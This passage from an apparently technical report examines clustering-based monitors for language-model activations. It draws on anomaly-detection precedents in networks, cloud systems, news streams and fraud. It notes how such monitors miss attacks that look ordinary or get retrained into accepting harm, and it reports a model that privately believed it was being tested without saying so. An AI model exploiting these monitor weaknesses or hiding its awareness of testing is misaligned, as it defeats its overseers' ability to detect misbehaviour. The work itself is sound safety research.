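A reviewer may be able to tell why the monitor flagged a new cluster by reading the requests in it. If the requests look ordinary, the reviewer needs a way to interpret the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which consist of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair, without labeled activations, to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to reconstruct the activation.

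Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those with other tools.

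For a flagged cluster, a reviewer could generate descriptions for 20 members and for 20 requests from the nearest established cluster, then look for ideas that recur only in the flagged one. For example, if a group of coding requests looked routine but half the descriptions mentioned hidden tests or avoiding detection, the reviewer would know to check for those. Describing individual members should be more reliable than describing the cluster's centre, because an average of many activations may be unlike any activation the model produces.

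This requires the monitor to keep a few complete vectors, since the describing model can't use vectors compressed to 50 numbers. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers take only 164 kilobytes. But the describing model is as large as the original, so describing one activation from every request, at 100 tokens per description, would add 10% to the service's computing. Describing 20 members of each of 50 new clusters would take only 100,000 tokens a day.

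Even a fluent description can contain details that the activation doesn't support, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth. This is a particular concern for unusual activations, since the two models may have seen few like them in training. Comparing the second model's vector with the original provides a partial check. If the two are far apart, the description has left something out, and the reviewer should rely on other evidence, such as the text or a rerun of the task.

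## Anomaly detection in networks, cloud systems and other data streams

Security teams and engineers ran anomaly detectors on computer networks, servers and payments long before language models existed. Their experience is a useful guide to what happens after deployment, when traffic keeps changing and someone has to handle the alarms. The more closely a setting resembles a language-model service, the more its lessons apply to monitoring activations.

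### Network intrusion detection

Network intrusion detection is one of the closer parallels to monitoring deployed language models, because the traffic comes from many users doing different things, attacks are rare, and attackers try to look ordinary. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators rarely used detectors that learn normal traffic, even though researchers had published so many of them.

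Sommer and Paxson argue that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks machine learning does well. A learning system is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at picking out things that don't. Mistakes also matter more. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Ordinary traffic varies enormously, and researchers have little realistic public data for testing. Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between the detector's report that something is unusual and the operator's need to know whether it breaks the site's rules.

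All of this applies to a clustering monitor, though reviewing flagged requests has become cheaper since 2010. At the prices assumed earlier, a language model can read a flagged request for $0.004, about a hundredth of the cost of a human review. This makes false alarms more affordable, but only for harms the reviewing model can recognise.

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector designed to run on cheap routers and to need no labelled attacks. It uses autoencoders, small neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic reconstructs similar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. If it turns the measurements (0.2, 0.4) into (0.21, 0.39), the root-mean-square error is 0.01. If it turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.4, 0.3), the error is 0.38, which would suggest an anomaly.

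Kitsune maintains running statistics on network traffic and gives older packets less weight, much as DenStream does. It groups related statistics, trains a separate autoencoder on each group, and feeds the reconstruction errors to a final autoencoder that learns which errors normally rise together. The autoencoders stay frozen after training.

The researchers tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a Wi-Fi network with nine household devices and three PCs. They trained it on 8 to 52 minutes of ordinary traffic, then launched nine kinds of attack, including one that infected a camera with the Mirai malware. Kitsune did about as well as detectors that could reread all the data, and better on some attacks. It was also fast, processing about 5,400 packets a second on one core of a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer.

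The detectors it beat included pcStream2, a stream-clustering algorithm that measures the Mahalanobis distance from each new point to the known clusters. The monitor proposed here is similar, so the result counts somewhat against it. However, the researchers ran pcStream2 only with its default settings, and earlier calculations showed that default settings can be a poor fit for a particular stream.

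Mirsky and colleagues reported detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but they chose the threshold that gave this rate using the test data, which an operator can't do. In one of the tests, the camera network carried about 870 packets a second. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a detector that raised an alarm for every flagged packet would produce about 3,000 false alarms an hour on that network.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) later compared Kitsune with the boxplot method, a simple textbook way of finding outliers, on the Mirai data. The boxplot method used only traffic volume and reached an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.968 for Kitsune. At each of two very low false positive rates, it detected 99.6% of the malicious traffic, while Kitsune detected 88.2% and 87.3%.

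The comparison shows only that the test was too easy to justify a complicated detector. A boxplot might still miss Mirai on a real network, and Kitsune might still be useful against other attacks. Tests of activation monitors could also be too easy. If the harmful prompts in a test are longer than the harmless ones, or come from newer accounts, a rule based only on length or account age might do as well as a clustering monitor, so researchers should include such rules as baselines.

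### Wrong alarms and harmless surprises

Precision counts every alarm on a harmless item as a mistake, but security analysts distinguish mistaken alarms from correct alarms about harmless events. For the 2022 study *99% False Positives*, Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners complained of very many false alarms. When the researchers asked further, they found that most of these were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly identified an event with a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator who scans the company's own network for weaknesses sets off the alarm for network scans.

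A 2024 analysis by Limin Yang and colleagues covered 115 million network alerts that one security operations centre had logged over four years, or about 79,000 a day. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks in that period. Many of the other alerts may have been about real attempts that failed, so they should not all be counted as errors.

The distinction matters to operators because the two problems have different solutions. Suppose a clustering monitor raises 1,000 alarms a day on harmless requests. In 100 cases, the request was ordinary but the monitor had recently deleted its cluster. In the other 900, the request was strange, like the Occitan poem. Better clustering and calibration can remove the first 100 alarms. The other 900 will remain however well the monitor measures distance, unless it also uses information about who sent the request and why. Reviewers should therefore record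 which kind of harmless alarm they have found.

Naveed and colleagues found that existing tools for monitoring machine-learning systems automate much of the detection, but people still do much of the configuration, investigation and response.

### Clustering network records

The most direct precedent for the proposed monitor is *ADWICE* (2004), in which Burbeck and Nadjm-Tehrani used BIRCH's running totals and tree to detect intrusions. They trained the system on 972,781 records of normal network sessions, which it summarised in at most 12,000 clusters. It then flagged new sessions that were too far from the nearest cluster. On a standard test set, it detected 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.8%.

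The 95% is misleading, because 92% of the attack records came from denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with traffic and are easy to see:

| Type of attack | Records in the test | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 229,853 | 99% |
| Scanning for weaknesses | 4,166 | 99% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 228 | about 90% |
| Gaining access from outside, for example by guessing a password | 16,189 | 31% |

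Without the denial-of-service records, the detection rate would be about 45%. Most of the missed attacks looked like ordinary use. Harmful requests to a language model may well resemble password guessing more than a denial-of-service flood, since a user asking for help with a crime writes much the same kind of sentence as anyone else.

Burbeck and Nadjm-Tehrani considered a false positive rate of 2 to 3% unacceptable in practice. They suggested using a list of machines and services known to behave oddly to keep their traffic away from the detector, and a second program to combine similar alarms that arrived close together. In the test, combining alarms reduced their number from about 239,000 to 5,561. The reduction would probably be smaller on real traffic, because attacks made up 81% of the test records and many of them were nearly identical.

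They also compared two rules for adding a point to a cluster. One limited the cluster's average radius, as BIRCH and DenStream do, and the other limited the new point's distance from the centre. The distance rule gave fewer false positives, which supports the earlier advice that a monitor built on DenStream should check this distance too.

Another experiment showed how quickly such a detector can learn to accept unfamiliar traffic. The researchers chose a type of attack that the detector didn't know, a sweep that looks for active machines, and treated it as harmless for the test. They retrained the detector on examples of the sweep labelled as normal, without rebuilding the model, and alarms on that class fell from 300 to 3. The experiment was meant to show that updating the detector is convenient, but it also shows how easily a mistaken approval could teach a clustering monitor to accept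 something harmful.

### Profiling computers at F-Secure

Sedaghatbaf and Ranta-aho also tried DenStream on logs from the security company F-Secure. The logs recorded how often each of about 2,000 computers ran each of about a million programs over 92 days. For each day, they built a table of computers and programs and reduced each computer's row to two or ten numbers. They used DenStream to cluster the computers and a separate test, closely related to CUSUM, to look for changes in each computer's numbers.

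On day 43 the test found that more than 100 computers had changed. The cause was benign, a pilot project that had started a few days earlier. Resetting DenStream after this change improved its accuracy by about 10%. On day 72, in the version with ten numbers per computer, more than 150 computers changed but soon changed back, so the system correctly left the clusters alone.

The logs had no labels, so the researchers assigned each computer to a group according to the largest of its numbers, then checked whether the clusters agreed. The accuracy therefore measures agreement with those groups, not how well the system detects attacks. The researchers also compressed each day's data separately, which does not guarantee that the first number means the same thing from one day to the next. Some of the apparent changes could therefore come from the compression. The same problem arises when a monitor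 keeps recomputing its PCA directions.

An office computer runs mostly the same programs every day, so a change from its past behaviour is informative even if other computers already behave that way. Most chatbot users have no such routine. The design would suit a company's own agents better, because each agent does the same job repeatedly and the operator can compare its behaviour with its own past.

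### Finding faults in cloud systems

Cloud providers have a simpler task, because server failures aren't deliberately concealed. *Data Stream Clustering for Online Anomaly Detection in Cloud Applications* (Sauvanaud, Silvestre and colleagues, 2015) clusters the monitoring data from each virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The method updates the clusters continuously and calculates two numbers that describe how the whole set is changing, so it can raise an alarm when the overall pattern changes as well as when a single point is far from the clusters. The researchers tested it on a small installation of the database MongoDB, both in normal operation and with anomalies.

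A later method by Gulenko and colleagues used BIRCH. According to the 2021 survey *Anomaly Detection and Failure Root Cause Analysis in (Micro)Service-Based Cloud Applications*, the method turns each service's measurements at a given moment into a vector and clusters these vectors during an initial training phase to form a baseline for that service. Because every service has its own baseline, an alarm also indicates where the fault is. The survey describes two later systems that take a similar approach.

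These systems show that engineers can build stream clustering into a running service, but they are weaker evidence that it would find misbehaviour in activations. Engineers choose measurements such as processor load and memory use because they know that faults affect them, whereas nobody chose the 4,096 numbers in an activation for this purpose. A fault in a server also tends to affect everything it does. Perhaps the nearest equivalent in a language-model service is a bad software update that changes every answer, which a clustering monitor should find much more easily than one dishonest agent.

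### Clustering a stream of news

The experiment whose vectors are most similar to activations comes from news monitoring. In *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring*, Vykhopen, Skorik and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace a system that groups each day's Ukrainian news articles, Telegram posts and comments from scratch. They turned every text into an embedding, reduced the embedding's dimensions, and compared two streaming algorithms with HDBSCAN, the batch method already in use. The streaming algorithms first learned from 68,917 texts collected over the preceding days. All three then clustered a new day's 11,466 texts, and a language model picked out and described the clusters that seemed to contain a narrative.

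| | HDBSCAN (batch) | DBSTREAM | DenStream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.592 | 0.327 | 0.685 |
| Training time | 13 s | 232 s | 3.6 s |
| Clusters found | 1,063 | 266 | 303 |
| Narratives that human judges accepted | 183 of 236 | 94 of 116 | 89 of 106 |

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when clusters are tight and far apart. DenStream had the best score and the shortest training time. DBSTREAM did worst on both, even though it was one of the two best algorithms in the broader comparison that Campana and Delmastro cite. Its slowness may be due more to the software than to the algorithm, since Vykhopen and colleagues also found problems in widely used implementations. An operator would need to test the implementation as well as the published method.

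Human judges accepted 84% of DenStream's narratives and 78% of HDBSCAN's, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors that could easily be chance. HDBSCAN produced about twice as many accepted narratives. Vykhopen and colleagues suggest that HDBSCAN may split one narrative into several clusters, and that DenStream may merge different ones. Merging two related stories does little harm in a news report, but merging clusters in a safety monitor could be the worst kind of error, because a small group of harmful requests might disappear into a large harmless one.

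The study is some evidence that DenStream can produce sensible groups from real, messy, multilingual text. But it clustered embeddings rather than activations, and the judges assessed whether the main stories made sense, not whether the algorithm had found something rare.

### Microsoft's summaries of user requests

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* describes the drift monitor ProxyDrift, the only one of these systems applied to a large language-model service. ProxyDrift runs in a Microsoft productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users. It tracks structured summaries because privacy rules prevent the developers from reading users' requests.

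After each session, a language model inside the protected environment fills in a form with 21 fields. The model judges 17 of them, such as what the user wants, the subject and the emotional tone. The other four, such as the language and the length, come directly from the request. Only the completed form leaves the environment, and the system tallies the forms daily.

The developers then compare the distribution of each field in live traffic with its distribution in the test set they use to evaluate the product. To make the distance d easier to interpret, they divide it by the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's proportions among the possible values:

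alignment = 1 − d / (average distance after shuffling)

If d is 0.1 and the average after shuffling is 0.4, the alignment is 0.75. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions no closer than the shuffled average score 0. The overall score is a weighted average of the field scores, with less weight on fields that largely repeat others.

An existing hand-made test set for creating Excel files scored only 0.284, while a synthetic set generated to match live traffic scored 0.917. The product's average accuracy rating was 4.29 out of 5 on the hand-made set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the hand-made set had probably been making the product look better than it was.

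The fields also helped engineers find a fault. Among questions about Excel files, users were somewhat more dissatisfied when the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling. The largest of these four differences was only 1.77 standard errors above average, so none would have met a strict alarm threshold. But engineers knew from the field names where to look, and they found that the software was removing some of this information before passing the file to the model. After they restored part of it, 8 of 20 sampled failures became satisfactory.

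An activation cluster has no such name, so if a monitor had reported that "cluster 418 has doubled", the engineers would have had nothing to check until someone read the requests in it, which the privacy rules forbid. An operator could combine the two approaches by attaching the forms to clusters. A reviewer would then learn, for example, that most of cluster 418 consists of urgent requests in German about spreadsheets.

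A form can record only what its designers thought to include, so a new kind of misbehaviour may leave all 21 fields unchanged. Rare values can also get lost. In tests where one model wrote a request from a form and another filled in a new form from the request, uncommon emotions such as curiosity often came back as "neutral". Finally, ProxyDrift measures how well test sets match ordinary use, which is much easier than detecting one harmful request in 100,000.

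### Where anomaly detection has worked

Engineers have also used clustering to monitor spacecraft. David Iverson of NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Inductive Monitoring System, which groups past readings from a healthy machine into clusters. It stores the range of each measurement within a cluster, forming a box around it, much like the monitors for image classifiers described earlier. The further a new reading lies from the nearest box, the more unusual it is. NASA has used the system to monitor the gyroscopes that control the International Space Station's orientation. When researchers later applied it to data from the space shuttle Columbia's last launch, it detected unusual temperatures in the left wing, recorded soon after foam struck it, although the researchers already knew where to look.

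The method suits this task because the machine is predictable. Engineers select a few related measurements, and physics limits how they can vary together. A component such as a gyroscope doesn't suddenly face new kinds of input, and its faults aren't deliberately hidden.

Card payments are a better comparison with a language-model service, because customers' habits change and criminals adapt. In 2018, Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied fraud detection using more than 75 million card transactions from three years. Investigators can check only a few transactions promptly, and the bank learns about most other frauds later, when customers dispute the charges. The researchers found that training separate classifiers on the investigators' recent findings and on the older, settled transactions worked better than training one classifier on both.

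Most of the advantage in detecting card fraud comes from feedback. Almost every cardholder eventually sees the bill and has a reason to report a payment they didn't make. The bank can also respond easily, by holding a payment and texting the customer. A language-model service can't ask a user whether a suspicious request was harmful and expect an honest answer. Fraud is also more common than harm in the running example, which occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000. In a widely used public dataset of European card payments, 492 of 284,807 transactions were fraudulent, or about 1 in 580. Because fraud detectors learn from labelled frauds, their success supports probes more than clustering.

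Some general-purpose anomaly detection services have been discontinued or soon will be. Amazon ended support in 2025 for Lookout for Metrics, which searched business data for anomalies, and Microsoft scheduled its Anomaly Detector for retirement on 1 October 2026. Amazon directed customers to other products with anomaly detection, such as its CloudWatch monitoring service. These withdrawals don't show how well the algorithms worked.

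The conditions that helped elsewhere are mostly missing from a public chatbot:

| Setting | Normal behaviour | How the operator learns the truth | Cheap response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space station gyroscope | A few related measurements | Engineers examine the equipment's data | Watch it more closely |
| Card payment | One customer's spending | The customer confirms or disputes it | Hold the payment and ask |
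| Cloud server | The load from one application | The service fails or keeps working | Restart it |
| Public chatbot | Any subject, in many languages | Often never | Send the request to another model |

Some uses of language models come closer to the first three rows. Suppose a company has an agent that only matches invoices with orders, 5,000 a day. Its activations should vary much less than those of a chatbot, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean five false alarms a day. The accounts department would discover many of the mistakes within weeks, and pausing a suspicious payment would do little harm. Monitoring such an agent follows Sommer and Paxson's advice to keep a detector's task narrow. The operator would still have to test whether an invoice that the agent approved without checking produces different activations from one that it checked properly.
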